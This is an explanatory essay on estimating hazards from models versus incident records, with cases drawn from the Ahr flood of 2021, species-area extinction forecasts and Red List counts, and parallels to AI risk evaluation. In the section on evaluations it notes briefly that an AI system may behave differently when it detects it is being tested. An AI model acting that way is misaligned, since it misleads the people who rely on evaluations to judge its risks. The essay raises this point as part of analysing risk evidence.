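# Model-based extrapolation versus observed incidents in estimating AI hazards

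## What are the two ways of estimating a hazard?

People can estimate a hazard in two ways. A model-based estimate extends a theory, a mechanism or a fitted trend beyond the cases anyone has observed. A record-based estimate counts what has already gone wrong. Ecologists have used both to estimate how fast species are dying out, and researchers and governments now use both for artificial intelligence (AI). The two often disagree, and each has misled people, sometimes into alarm and sometimes into complacency. Floods are the easiest example to start with, because hydrologists have long experience with both methods and can sometimes check their estimates against later floods.

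### A flood higher than any on record

Suppose a river town wants to know the chance that next year will bring a flood higher than any on record. By 2019 the gauge at Altenahr, on the river Ahr in western Germany, had 74 years of readings, and the highest flow among them was 236 cubic metres per second, in June 2016. In July 2021 a flood peaked at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 cubic metres per second and killed 134 people in the Ahr valley.

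The town can estimate the hazard from the river gauge if it has decades of readings and some confidence that the river will go on behaving as it has. Counting past floods can't show how likely a flood higher than any on record is, because there are none to count. So hydrologists fit a curve to the peak flow of each year and use the far end of the curve to estimate how likely rare floods are. Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022), in *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*, did this after the disaster, using the same standard formula for yearly maxima that the state's environment office uses for the Ahr. The curve fitted the 74 readings very well, but it gave the 2021 flood a return period of more than 100 million years, meaning a chance below 1 in 100 million in any one year.

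The valley had seen a flood of about that size in 1804, and a smaller but still deadly one in 1910. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2021) pointed out that the valley's flood maps left out both because they were based on flows measured after 1947. Vorogushyn and colleagues then added five older floods, whose flows other researchers had reconstructed from high-water marks and old river cross-sections, and refitted the curve.

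| | Gauge readings only | With five older floods |
|---|---|---|
| Flow expected once in 100 years | 227 m³/s | 315 m³/s |
| Flow expected once in 1,000 years | 322 m³/s | 609 m³/s |
| Return period of the 2021 flood | over 100 million years | about 8,700 years (90% interval: 2,600 to 58,700) |

Adding five data points with wide error bars cut the estimate by a factor of more than 10,000. Even the second estimate probably understates the hazard. Most yearly peaks on the Ahr come in winter, but the largest floods have come in summer, so large floods may well have different causes from small ones. If they do, a curve fitted mostly to small winter floods is a poor guide to large summer ones, even if it fits the data well.

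In *Dark Speculation*, a paper on AI risk, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn of a cruder version of this mistake, the "Lucretius problem", in which people assume the worst event in memory is the worst that could happen. Fitting a curve is meant to guard against this, but it works only up to a point. The Bureau of Reclamation, the US agency that runs many of the dams in the American West, gives rough limits in its *Hydrologic Hazard Analysis* (2019). Flow readings from a single site typically support estimates down to a chance of 1 in 100 a year, and 1 in 200 at best. Adding geological traces of ancient floods at the site typically extends this to 1 in 4,000, and pooling several kinds of data from the whole region typically extends it to 1 in 40,000. The agency needs estimates beyond 1 in 10,000 for its most dangerous dams, and it concedes that nobody can verify an extrapolation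 far past the data.

The town's other option is to estimate the flood from its causes. A physical model starts with a storm of a given size, calculates how much of the rain soaks in and how much runs off, and then calculates how high the water gets as the runoff moves down the channel. The model can describe a flood that nobody has ever seen, but it needs a lot of information, including how heavy the rain can be and where it falls, how wet the ground already is, how much snow is on it, and the slopes, vegetation and shape of the river bed.

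A model-based estimate can fail if its input is wrong, such as the storm assumed in designing a dam. For more than 75 years, American engineers have designed high-hazard dams and nuclear plants around the "probable maximum precipitation", in theory the most rain physically possible at a place. To estimate it, they take a large storm from a catalogue, decide whether it could have struck the site, and scale up its rain to match the moistest air that could occur there. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) found no compelling case that rainfall has an upper limit, and little scientific support for the scaling step. Real storms have exceeded some of the estimated maximums.

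A physical model can also leave out a mechanism. Vorogushyn and colleagues simulated a flood on the lower Ahr using the estimated peak flow of 1804, which they also took as their figure for 2021. The simulated flood covered far more of the valley than the official extreme-flood map showed, but less than the real flood of 2021. The simulation did not account for the debris that had jammed under the bridges and made the water back up.

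### Hazard, exposure and harm

A *hazard* is something that could cause harm, whether or not it has done so yet. The river Ahr is a hazard, and so is an AI system that can write working attack code. *Harm* is the damage itself. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adopts nearly the same definition of risk for AI from an international standard on product safety. *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as years lived beside a river, hours of use, or number of conversations with a chatbot.

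An *incident* is a recorded event in which a system caused or nearly caused harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD, use "AI incident" only for events that led to actual harm and class near misses as "AI hazards". Their definition separates actual harm from potential harm, but the wider one is more useful for assessing a record because near misses also happened and can be counted.

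Exposure matters because of a simple identity:

expected harm = exposure × harm per unit of exposure

This is true by definition, since the second factor is an average. It is useful because it separates two things that people tend to confuse: how much a product is used and how dangerous each use is. If ten times as many people use a chatbot and each conversation becomes half as dangerous, expected harm goes up fivefold, even though the product has become safer.

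The second factor can be divided further. Insurers often model total losses as a random number of events, each with a random size, and Carpenter and colleagues start from the same model for AI catastrophes. If events occur at an average rate of λ per unit of exposure, the average harm per event is *m*, and the size of an event does not depend on how many there are, then the expected harm over an exposure *t* is *t* × λ × *m*. A long record of small accidents can give a good estimate of λ for small accidents, but it may contain no information about the rare, very large events that could account for most of *m*.

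### A difference of degree

The two methods overlap, since each relies on both records and a model. The gauge readings could be applied to a flood like that of 2021 only by fitting a curve to them, so the estimate from the gauge was also model-based. The physical method, in turn, depends on records. Estimates of maximum rainfall for much of the eastern United States depend heavily on a single storm at Smethport, Pennsylvania, in July 1942, which dropped 780 millimetres in four and a half hours. The area had no conventional rain gauge, and the measurement comes from a mason jar.

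So every extrapolation leans on data somewhere, and what differs is how far it goes beyond them. Counts lean on assumptions in turn. On average,

recorded events = exposure × event rate × detection probability

where the *detection probability* is the chance that an event, having happened, enters the record. Suppose a database holds 20 incidents from 10 million conversations. If people report every event, the rate is 1 in 500,000 conversations. If they report one event in ten, it is 1 in 50,000, and if they report one in a hundred, 1 in 5,000. The count of 20 is the same in all three cases, and nothing in it reveals which is right.

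Detection can also depend on the size of the event. On the river Ahr, the 2021 flood destroyed the gauges at Müsch and Altenahr before it peaked, so they did not record the peak, the most important reading. River sediments have the opposite bias, because small and moderate floods leave no lasting trace in the floodplain. Leipzig University's *Sediments of the Ahr river show recurring high-magnitude flood events* (2026) describes deposits from the violent floods of 2021, 1910 and 1804, and from a previously unknown one near the end of the fifth century.

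The sediments are good evidence that the curve was too optimistic, but not that such floods come about every 375 years. That figure comes from dividing 1,500 years by four floods, and it would make such floods more than twenty times as frequent as the refitted curve implies for the flood of 2021. The calculation assumes that the floodplain has preserved every large flood. It also starts at the oldest flood found, which makes floods look more frequent than they are, and counts the 1910 flood as equal to the 2021 flood, although the best estimate of the 1910 flow is less than half as large.

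### Where evaluations fit

AI researchers can also use evaluations, a source of evidence that a river town mostly lacks. An *evaluation* is a deliberate test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, usually in a controlled setting. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, divides the evidence about AI risk into experimental (evaluations and simulations), historical (incident reports and other observations) and expert (structured judgments by specialists).

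Estimating a hazard from an evaluation takes both observation and modelling. An evaluation provides an observation, such as whether a system broke into a test network. But the test takes place in a laboratory, so estimating harm in the world requires a model of who would use the ability, against whom, and past what defences. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat evaluations as evidence that a capability exists, but as poor evidence of how likely or how damaging its use would be. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, whose output must be stated in terms of likelihood and harm.

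Evaluations can overestimate or underestimate a hazard. A system may pass a test that resembles nothing in real use, or may behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested. Carpenter and colleagues add that testers look only for dangers they have thought of. They sort possible catastrophes into those already observed, those imagined but not yet observed, and those nobody has imagined. Incident records cover the first group, and models or evaluations can cover the second. There is no direct evidence about the third, so they recommend that institutions regularly write detailed disaster scenarios.

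The workshop's participants also criticised the historical evidence. Companies may publicise their successes more than their failures, and reports often omit how much of an attack was carried out by the AI rather than a person. Expert judgment can fill gaps, but it is slow to collect and open to bias. Experts also struggle without data to calibrate on, so their judgment is not really independent of the other evidence. If ten specialists have all read the same evaluation, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

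### When has an estimate misled?

An estimate that differs from what happened has not necessarily misled anyone. It has to have been about the same quantity and the same period as the outcome. An evaluation showing that a system can plan an attack is not wrong because nobody attacked, since it concerned an ability and not an event. Probabilities need particular care. A flood with a 1-in-400 chance each year has to come in some year, and its arrival does not refute the estimate. Two floods of a supposed 1-in-100-million size within 218 years do refute it. (Nobody had issued that figure as a forecast. Vorogushyn and colleagues worked it out afterwards, from readings available before the flood, which is a kind of *backtesting*: asking what a method would have predicted for a period whose outcome is known.)

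The outcome also has to be recorded in enough detail to compare with the estimate. The Ahr gauges were gone, so people had to reconstruct the peak flow of the 2021 flood. KIT's early assessment was that it might have been similar to the 1910 peak, at about 500 cubic metres per second. A later reconstruction from high-water marks doubled that figure. The old flood maps had a large error by either figure, but the size of the error depended on which one was used. When the record is less complete, it can be unclear whether an estimate was too high or too low.

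A warning can also change the outcome. If a town evacuates because of a flood map and nobody dies when the flood comes, the map should be judged by the height of the water, not by the number of deaths. The hazard and the harm are harder to separate with AI. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in testing may add safeguards or hold the system back, and if no harm follows, that is not evidence against the test.

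A reassuring estimate can also change outcomes. The official map of an extreme flood showed fairly little danger to the built-up parts of Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, the town where 69 of the 134 dead had lived. Whether a better map would have saved them is speculation, as Vorogushyn and colleagues acknowledge.

### Extinctions and AI

Ecologists have a similar dispute over how many species die out when habitat is lost. Larger areas hold more species, and ecologists have used this species-area relationship to predict how many species will disappear when people clear a forest. Others have compared those predictions with the lists of species known to have died out. This comparison faces all the difficulties described above: a species may survive for decades after its habitat has gone, many species vanish before anyone has described them, and conservationists act on the warnings.

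For AI, there are more than two kinds of evidence to compare. Forecasters extend trends in what AI systems can do, evaluators test particular systems, and incident databases collect reports of harm from systems in use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that such reports can help to spot new risks and price insurance. AI systems also change faster than the Ahr, which was more or less the same river in 2021 as when the gauge measured it in 1950. The system behind last year's incident report may no longer be in use, and its successor may be able to do a good deal more.

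## Why did species-area models predict more extinctions than were recorded?

Biologists recorded far fewer extinctions than the famous forecasts of mass extinction by the year 2000 had predicted. Most of the early forecasts were based on guesses, or on deforestation rates that were much too high, and not on the formula relating species to area, which is commonly blamed for the exaggeration. Later forecasts did use the formula, and the usual way of applying it can exaggerate the immediate losses. But the formula is better suited to predicting how many species will die out eventually, and critics often compared its results with the number that had died out so far.

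### From area to species

Ecologists usually write the species-area relationship (SAR) as

S = cA^z

where S is the number of species, A is the area, and c and z are constants fitted to data. The exponent z sets how quickly the number of species grows with area. If z is 0.25, a forest has to be 16 times as large to hold twice as many species.

To predict extinctions, ecologists run the rule backwards. A forest of area A holds cA^z species. If people clear an area a, the forest that remains should hold c(A − a)^z. Dividing the number after clearing by the number before gives the share that survives, so

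share of species lost = 1 − (1 − a/A)^z

The constant c cancels out, so a forecaster needs only the share of habitat lost and a value for z to estimate the share of species lost. This is useful in the tropics, where the total number of species is unknown.

| Habitat lost | Species lost if z = 0.10 | if z = 0.15 | if z = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.8% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 9.9% | 15.9% |
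| 90% | 20.6% | 29.2% | 43.8% |

Most forecasts have used a z of about 0.25. Fattorini and Borges (2012), in *Species-area relationships underestimate extinction rates*, point out that this is a high value, typical of islands, and that samples of continuous mainland habitat usually give 0.1 to 0.2. A small patch inside a large forest contains many species that could not survive there if the patch were isolated, because individuals keep arriving from the surrounding forest. Few newcomers reach an island, so a small island holds fewer species than a mainland patch of the same size, which makes the curve steeper and z higher.

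The species-area formula treats cleared land as empty of species. It also has no time term, so it gives the number of species that a smaller forest can hold, but not how long the surplus species will take to disappear.

### What the early forecasts used

In *The Sinking Ark* (1979), the environmentalist Norman Myers suggested that the world might lose a million species in the last quarter of the twentieth century, or 40,000 a year. He assumed the million, introducing it with the words "Let us suppose", and divided by 25 rather than using the species-area formula. The economist Julian Simon, who thought these forecasts baseless, quotes the passage at length in *The Statistical Flummery About Species Loss*. Myers himself put known extinctions since 1900 at about one a year, nearly all of them mammals and birds.

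In a 1980 report for President Carter, the biologist Thomas Lovejoy forecast that 15 to 20% of all species would be gone by 2000. Lugo (1988), in *Estimating Reductions in the Diversity of Tropical Forest Species*, reviewed a dozen such forecasts and could find no basis for five of them. Lovejoy based his on an assumed curve linking forest loss to species loss. By Lugo's account, he had discussed five possible curves and used one of them. On that curve, clearing half of a forest eliminates a third of its species, compared with 16% under the species-area formula with z = 0.25.

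The deforestation figures were a bigger problem. Lovejoy's calculation assumed the tropics would lose 47 to 67% of their forest by 2000, but rates from a United Nations survey implied about 12%. Lugo found that with the UN rates, Lovejoy's curve gives a loss of 9% of tropical forest species instead of 33 to 50%. The species-area formula would have given about 3% with the same rates.

Paul and Anne Ehrlich's 1981 forecast did not use area in this way either. One of their calculations started with an extinction rate of 1% of species a year and increased that rate by 3.5% a year: 1.5% for population growth, 1% for the growing impact of rich countries and 1% for forest loss. On these figures, half the species in tropical forests would be gone early in the twenty-first century and all of them by 2025. That year has passed, and tropical forests still contain many species. Lugo objected that nothing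 in such a function slows its growth, and that a small change in the starting rate greatly changes the result.

Lugo traces only one forecast on the list, Daniel Simberloff's of 1986, to the species-area formula. Simberloff used z = 0.25, assumed that clearing would stop in 2000, and estimated a loss of 15% of plant species, far less than Lovejoy or the Ehrlichs had forecast. Lugo's table gives this as a loss "by the end of this century". Myers (1988), in *Tropical Forests and Their Species*, another chapter of the same volume, calls it the "ultimate loss" in Amazonia and expects some extinctions there to come as late as the twenty-second century. Myers's reading fits the formula better, since the formula contains no dates. A forecast of eventual loss could easily have become a forecast for 2000 as one author cited another.

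By then Myers was using island theory too. The chapter's rule of thumb is that a habitat that loses 90% of its area will eventually lose half its species, which corresponds to a z of 0.30. In another article, *Mass extinction*, he reported a range of a quarter to a half of all species, but spread the loss over several centuries.

The failure of the forecasts for 2000 is therefore poor evidence against the formula, although people have often used it that way. Lovejoy defended the 1980 forecast in Scientific American's *Extinction Countdown*, calling it "not far off" because 13% of birds, 25% of mammals and 41% of amphibians are now rated as facing possible extinction on the international Red List of threatened species. But these species are still only in danger, while the forecast was about species that would be extinct by 2000.

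### The first individual and the last

The ecologists Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell made the most influential criticism of the formula in *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011). They argued that it gives the wrong answer even when the inputs are right. A surveyor can list a species after finding one individual, but the species dies out only when every individual is gone, which requires losing a much larger area than the surveyor has to search to find one.

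The mathematics is simplest if every individual is equally likely to be anywhere in the forest, independently of the others. Suppose the whole forest has area A and holds S species, and species i has Nᵢ individuals. A single individual lies outside a sampled area a with probability 1 − a/A, so all Nᵢ of them lie outside it with probability (1 − a/A)^Nᵢ. Adding up over all species gives the expected number found in the area:

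S(a) = S − Σ (1 − a/A)^Nᵢ

This is the SAR under random placement. The *endemics-area relationship* (EAR) gives the number of species found only within the area. For a species to live nowhere else, all its individuals must be inside, which has probability (a/A)^Nᵢ. The expected number of these endemic species is

E(a) = Σ (a/A)^Nᵢ

If a species has four trees scattered independently at random through a forest, half the forest will contain at least one of them with probability 15/16, but all four with probability only 1/16. A surveyor who starts at a random point and keeps widening the search will find the first tree, on average, after covering a fifth of the forest and the last after covering four fifths.

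Trees grow in clumps and birds have ranges, so real organisms are not distributed at random. He and Hubbell therefore used data on mapped trees in eight large forest plots and on the ranges of 279 species of passerines (perching birds) in the continental United States. They compared how many species occurred in areas of different sizes with how many occurred nowhere else. To make the curves comparable, they expressed the losses from the EAR in the same form as the standard formula, with a separate exponent. The average exponent was 0.174 for the SAR and 0.094 for the EAR.

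If people clear 25% of a habitat, the standard formula with z = 0.25 gives

1 − 0.75^0.25 = 6.9% of species lost

and the average exponent from the EAR gives

1 − 0.75^0.094 = 2.7%

The standard formula overestimates extinctions by 160%. Much of this gap comes from using the conventional slope of 0.25 instead of the 0.174 that He and Hubbell measured. With the measured slope, the formula predicts a loss of 4.9% of species, an overestimate of about 83%.

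This comparison counted a species as lost if it was confined to one part of a plot or map, and so would vanish if someone cleared that part and nothing else happened afterwards. None of these losses were real extinctions. Stuart Pimm, a conservation ecologist at Duke University who had used the formula for years, complained in a comment on ConservationBytes' *over estimating extinction rates* (2011) that the paper reported no extinction rates. Dov Sax of Brown University was more sympathetic. He told Gewin (2011), in *Hidden Assumption Inflates Species-Loss Predictions*, that the species-area method had been "dead on" in a handful of cases but had not worked well in many others. Sax said the next step was to test the new method against actual losses.

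### Why "always" was too strong

The word "always" in He and Hubbell's title provoked a separate argument about the mathematics. At the moment of clearing,

species lost at once = all species − species still present in the remaining area

A species that is absent from the remaining area must have lived only in the cleared area. Counting the species endemic to the cleared area must therefore give the same answer as subtracting the number of survivors from the original total, however the species are distributed. The statistician Bob O'Hara made this point within days of publication, in *Species-area relationships don't overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011).

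Under random placement, the species-area relationship (SAR) and the endemics-area relationship (EAR) predict the same number of extinctions. If area a is lost from a total area A, the SAR predicts that S − Σ (a/A)^Nᵢ of the original S species remain, where Nᵢ is the number of individuals of species i. The predicted loss is Σ (a/A)^Nᵢ, which is exactly the EAR. The SAR does not overestimate extinctions in this case, even though a species' first individual is still much easier to encounter than its last is to remove. That difference therefore can't fully explain the overestimate.

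The number of species lost depends on the shape of the cleared area as well as its size. Suppose a forest is divided into 16 equal squares in a four-by-four grid and has 24 species, one for each pair of squares that share a side, with each species living only in its pair. If loggers clear half the forest as a solid block two rows deep, 10 species lose both their squares. If they clear the same area in a chessboard pattern, no species disappears immediately, because each keeps one square.

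Ecologists usually measure species-area curves in compact areas such as squares. If loggers cut a round hole in the middle of a forest, the remaining forest is a ring, which reaches into more parts of the landscape than a compact block of equal area and so usually holds more species. A curve measured in compact areas will then overestimate the losses. If loggers instead work inward from the edges and leave a compact block, the same curve gives roughly the right immediate loss, and an endemics-area relationship (EAR) measured in compact areas underestimates it. O'Hara illustrated the problem with a sheet of paper, which cannot be cut so that both the piece removed and the piece left are circles.

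In *Geometry and scale in species-area relationships* (*Nature*, 2012), Pereira, Borda-de-Água and Martins similarly objected that the result was not general, because the layout of the destruction can change it. *He and Hubbell reply* (2012) rejected this objection. Axelsen, Roll and colleagues (2013) revisited the mathematics in a comment on the original paper and defended the backward method.

He and Hubbell were more precise in their reply to that comment, *Estimating extinction from species-area relationships* (2013), than in their original paper. They agreed that the backward method is correct if species are randomly distributed, or if one uses the number of species in the area that actually remains. But they objected that nobody uses that number in practice, because getting it requires a survey of what survives or a list of the species confined to the destroyed part. Researchers use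 a power law instead, which makes the calculation incorrect. He and Hubbell concluded that nobody should use the backward method to estimate extinctions until there is better theory.

This is a good argument against applying S = cA^z to a remnant regardless of its shape. It does not support the word "always", because whether there is an error, and how large it is, depends on how people clear the land. Storch and colleagues (2012) also expected the lost and remaining areas to differ in shape in nature, which would affect the slopes of both curves.

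### Species bound to die out

In the chessboard forest, no species disappears on the day of the clearing, but every species has lost half its habitat and survives only in isolated squares. Some of those populations may be too small to last. Ecologists use the term *extinction debt* for species that are still alive but bound to die out because of habitat already lost.

Pimm explained the difference by imagining that something destroys 95% of a habitat overnight. The only species missing the next morning are those that lived entirely within the destroyed area. Many others will survive for a while in the remaining 5%, in populations too small to be viable. With the average exponent from He and Hubbell, the immediate loss would be about 25% of species, while the standard formula with the island value of 0.25 gives 53%. Pimm argues that the island value is the right one for the eventual loss,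 because the remaining patches have become islands. Lian Pin Koh, then at ETH Zurich, told the environmental news site Mongabay that He and Hubbell had analysed species accumulation curves, which show how a list grows as a surveyor covers more ground, whereas forecasters use curves fitted to whole islands. Matthews, Triantis and colleagues later compared the two kinds of curve using data from habitat islands and published the result as *Island species–area relationships and species accumulation curves are not equivalent* (2016).

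Direct evidence shows that delayed losses happen. In 1914 the damming of a river for the Panama Canal turned a forested hill into Barro Colorado Island. *Erosion of tropical bird diversity over a century is influenced by abundance* (2021) reports that 62 of the island's 228 resident bird species, or 27%, have since disappeared from it. These species were living on the island after the water rose, so none was confined to the flooded land, and the EAR would not have predicted any of these losses. The losses are local, though, and a species that has disappeared from the island may still be common on the mainland.

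The delay between habitat loss and extinction makes forecasts hard to check. Suppose that clearing a forest dooms 100 species, and that half of those still alive die out every 50 years. After 20 years, 24 will be extinct. The count would be the same if the clearing had doomed only 32 species and half of those still alive died out every 10 years, although the eventual loss would be about a third as large. An early count can therefore refute a forecast only if the forecast specifies how quickly the species will die out.

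Extinction debt protects good forecasts from unfair criticism, but it also protects bad ones. If someone predicts that 100 species will die out at some unspecified time, any count from 0 to 100 is compatible with the prediction. He made a fair point when he told Gewin, "Currently no method exists that describes extinction debt." Ecologists had used the idea to explain why recorded losses were lower than predicted, often without independently estimating how many extinctions were still to come or how soon they should happen.

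Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell concluded that extinction debt "as currently defined" was largely a sampling artefact. They meant that the gap between predicted and immediate losses would appear even if no surviving species were doomed, so its size does not measure the debt. This is correct, but they did not follow surviving populations over time, so they could not show that the real debt was small. According to Mongabay, Hubbell accepted that extinction debt exists but thought it less common than others had estimated. The 2011 paper also warned against complacency about habitat loss.

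Rybicki and Hanski (2013) partly reconciled the two sides in *Species-area relationships and extinctions caused by habitat loss and fragmentation*. They simulated large numbers of species in varied landscapes and then removed habitat. The endemics-area relationship (EAR) gave the number of species that died out immediately. Many others had unviable populations and died out soon afterwards, and a mainland species-area relationship (SAR) with a slope of about 0.1 approximated these short-term losses well. The island SAR, with a slope of about 0.25, predicted the long-term losses. On this account, He and Hubbell's figure of 160% compares an eventual loss with an immediate one, and it is reasonable to call the difference an overestimate only if the forecaster meant the immediate loss.

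In the simulations, every version of the curve underestimated extinctions when less than about 20% of the landscape was still forest and that forest was highly fragmented. The formula uses only the total area that remains, not how it is divided. Rybicki and Hanski suggest grouping the remaining fragments into clusters, which reduces extinctions without adding habitat. These are all simulation results, so they show which curve suits which question only if the simulated populations behave like real ones.

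The backward method is still in use. *Combined impacts of deforestation and wildlife trade on tropical biodiversity are severely underestimated* (2018) forecasts that 52 to 92 of the 308 forest birds it examines in Sundaland, the region around Borneo, Sumatra and Java, will go extinct there by 2100. The species-area formula can't predict when extinctions will happen, so if most of those birds are still alive in 2100, ecologists will have to work out whether the forecast was wrong or just too early.

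### Tests against known extinctions

The birds of eastern North America are a good test because people cleared the forest long ago and ornithologists know the birds well. By 1872 only about half of the forest remained. The region has about 200 bird species, and four have gone extinct. With z = 0.25, the formula predicts 32 extinctions, so critics regarded the region as a clear case of the formula failing.

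Pimm and Askins (1995), in *Forest losses predict bird extinctions in eastern North America*, replied that the critics should have counted only the species that the loss of the eastern forest could have wiped out. Most of the 200 species also live elsewhere, so at most 28 were at risk. For 28 species, the formula predicts 4.5 extinctions. Pimm has often cited this prediction as a success, since four species are extinct and a fifth is close to extinction.

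The correction was right, but the match is less impressive than it looks. The 1995 paper's abstract describes a prediction lower than the number of extinctions observed. Fattorini and Borges apply a mainland value of z to the same birds, and so use them as an example of underestimation. In a passage that Simon quotes, Simberloff put the surviving forest at 1 to 2% of its original extent, which would make the prediction much higher.

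| Species at risk | Forest lost | z | Predicted extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 0.25 | 32 |
| 28 | 50% | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| 28 | 50% | 0.15 | 2.8 |
| 28 | 98% | 0.25 | 17 |

Every row has the same four recorded extinctions. There is a good reason to reject the first row, but the choice among the others depends on what counts as forest and whether the remaining patches behaved like islands. There are too few birds for four extinctions to show whether 2.8 or 4.5 is the better prediction. Simberloff also thought deforestation was probably not decisive for two of the lost species, the passenger pigeon and the Carolina parakeet. If so, the prediction of 4.5 is close to the recorded number partly by luck.

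Puerto Rico is a clearer case of overestimation. Lugo reports that people reduced the island's primary forest by 99%, although regrown forest and shaded coffee plantations kept total tree cover from falling below 10 to 15%. Even with 15% tree cover, the formula with z = 0.25 predicts a loss of 38% of species. The island lost seven of its 60 bird species, or 12%, over 500 years. Delayed extinctions are not a very convincing explanation for the difference over such a long period. Lugo attributes the birds' survival to their generalist habits and to the regrown forests and coffee plantations on the mountaintops, which served as refuges.

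The error comes from treating cleared land as if no species could live there. ConservationBytes describes a version of the formula, published the year before He and Hubbell's paper, that accounts for how well each group of species tolerates the land around the remaining forest and subtracts habitat damaged by being near a forest edge. Counting usable farmland reduces the predicted losses, while subtracting damaged edges increases them.

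Fattorini and Borges collected cases in which the formula predicted too few losses.

| | Habitat lost | Predicted loss | Recorded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies in Flanders, 20th century | 39% | 12% | about 30% |
| Butterflies in Rome, 1880–1999 | about 50% | 16% | 45% |
| Dung-eating scarab beetles in Rome, 1880–1999 | about 50% | 16% | 65% |
| Forest dung beetles in Madagascar, since 1953 | about 50% | 10–16% | 43% |

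Fattorini and Borges also looked at darkling beetles on the Aegean islands, where collectors had stopped finding about a quarter of the species. According to the islands' species-area curve, which has a steep slope of 0.412, losing that many species would require the loss of about 53% of the beetles' habitat, which they thought unrealistic.

These cases show that the formula doesn't always predict more extinctions than are recorded. They don't show that it usually predicts too few, because Fattorini and Borges chose well-documented examples rather than surveying systematically. Most of the losses are also local, so a butterfly that has vanished from Rome may survive elsewhere in Italy. And Rome's insects faced other pressures besides shrinking habitat. The dung-eaters fared worst, perhaps because a modern city has few horses and cattle.

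Thomas and Williamson (2012), in *Extinction and climate change*, argued that He and Hubbell's SAR estimates were biased, that their data were unsuitable for calculating extinction risks, and that they had overlooked evidence about climate change that did not depend on the SAR. He and Hubbell summarized this more mildly, as the point that species die out for many reasons besides habitat loss, and agreed with it. A formula could therefore overestimate the extinctions caused by clearing and still underestimate the total from all causes.

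Fattorini and Borges think their deforestation cases avoid this difficulty, because the species involved live only in forest. Their most striking case is the beetles of Madagascar. Collectors searched widely and failed to find 22 of the 51 known species, far more than the formula predicts for the loss of half the forest since 1953. But people had been clearing Madagascar for centuries before 1953, and some of the missing beetles may be delayed losses from that earlier clearing. Myers wrote in 1988 that only 5% of the island's primary vegetation was still undisturbed. If the beetles had only that 5% left, the formula with z = 0.25 predicts a loss of 53% of species, more than the 43% recorded.

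## How much does the record of extinctions miss?

Critics of the species-area formula compared its predictions with the number of species known to have died out, which is incomplete. That number is probably close to the truth for birds and mammals, but the real figure for all species together could be dozens or even hundreds of times higher, and nobody has a reliable way to narrow that range.

### How a species comes to count as extinct

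The usual source for recorded extinctions is the Red List, which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps to rate how close species are to extinction. The list of extinct species is a by-product. Before a species appears on that list, people have to describe it, assess it, search for it and conclude that it is extinct.

*Guidelines for Using the IUCN Red List Categories and Criteria* (IUCN, 2024) discourages assessors from listing species that nobody has formally described, and it excludes species that died out before 1500. About half of Hawaii's bird species disappeared in the 500 years before Europeans reached the islands in 1778, and none of them is on the list.

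Specialists then have to assess the species. By July 2026 they had assessed 175,909, according to The Namibian's *Species' ingenious survival strategies no match for human destruction*. That is about 8% of the animals and plants that scientists have described. Many of the assessed species are classed as Data Deficient, meaning the assessors knew too little to reach a verdict.

The last two steps are the hardest. The IUCN requires exhaustive surveys of all known or likely habitat, at the right times of day and year, and over a period that suits the species' life cycle. Assessors may list a species as extinct only if there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died. The rule is strict because protection and funding usually stop once a species is listed as extinct. Conservationists call giving up on a species too early the "Romeo Error", after Romeo, who killed himself because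 he wrongly believed Juliet was dead.

This caution makes sense for protecting species, but it biases the count downwards. IUCN marks some critically endangered species as "Possibly Extinct", meaning they are probably extinct but might survive somewhere. In 2020 this tag and a similar one for species possibly extinct in the wild applied to 986 entries, more than the 882 species then listed as extinct.

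The extinction count also lags behind the extinctions themselves. Birdwatchers last confirmed a slender-billed curlew in Morocco in 1995, but IUCN didn't declare the species extinct until 2025 (Artensterben, *Slender-billed curlew*, 2025). The same update included an Australian bandicoot that collectors last caught in 1907. IUCN moved 310 species to the extinct category within five years, but Catherine Numa, who coordinates a species programme in the Mediterranean, explained in Noticias Ambientales' *Last year 44 species were declared extinct* that the number depends on which studies are under way. A year may have many new entries only because somebody finished a large survey.

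Some species are also wrongly presumed extinct. The Lord Howe stick insect turned up alive in 2001 after nearly a century, according to Discover, and a water beetle from New Caledonia has been listed as extinct since 1996 although collectors later found it. Such cases are few compared with the species whose status is still undecided.

### What to divide by

The gaps are very uneven. *The Sixth Mass Extinction* (Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine, 2022) compares the 2020 list's coverage of different groups.

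| | Known species | Assessed | Listed as extinct | Extinct, as share of those assessed with enough data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and mammals | 17,642 | 97% | 249 | 1.5% |
| Molluscs | 83,584 | 10.5% | 299 | 4.6% |
| Insects | about 1.05 million | 0.9% | 63 | 0.9% |

The IUCN had 55 specialist groups for birds and mammals and 17 for all invertebrates, although invertebrates make up at least 95% of known animal species. Biologists often have very little evidence about a species. They know 48% of 2,198 mantis species from only one specimen each.

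An extinction rate calculated from such data depends on how many species are in the denominator. The biogeographer John Briggs argued that insects were in little danger because, of 25,260 species of butterflies, tiger beetles, dragonflies and damselflies evaluated, only three had died out. Cowie and colleagues found that IUCN had assessed only 5,877 of these species, including just four of more than 2,300 tiger beetles. The figure of 25,260 was the number of known species, so Briggs had in effect counted every unassessed species as surviving.

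Dividing by the number of assessed species is better, but it can overestimate extinctions. IUCN had enough data to assess 1,042 species of butterflies and moths, and listed 27 as extinct. If the same share applied to all 158,570 known species, about 4,100 would be extinct. But 973 of the assessed species were butterflies, of which only four were extinct, while 23 of the 69 moths were. A third of the world's moths are unlikely to have vanished, so assessors had probably picked out moths that people already thought were lost. Cowie and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and the obvious remedy is to choose species at random.

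### From 200 snails to 200,000 species

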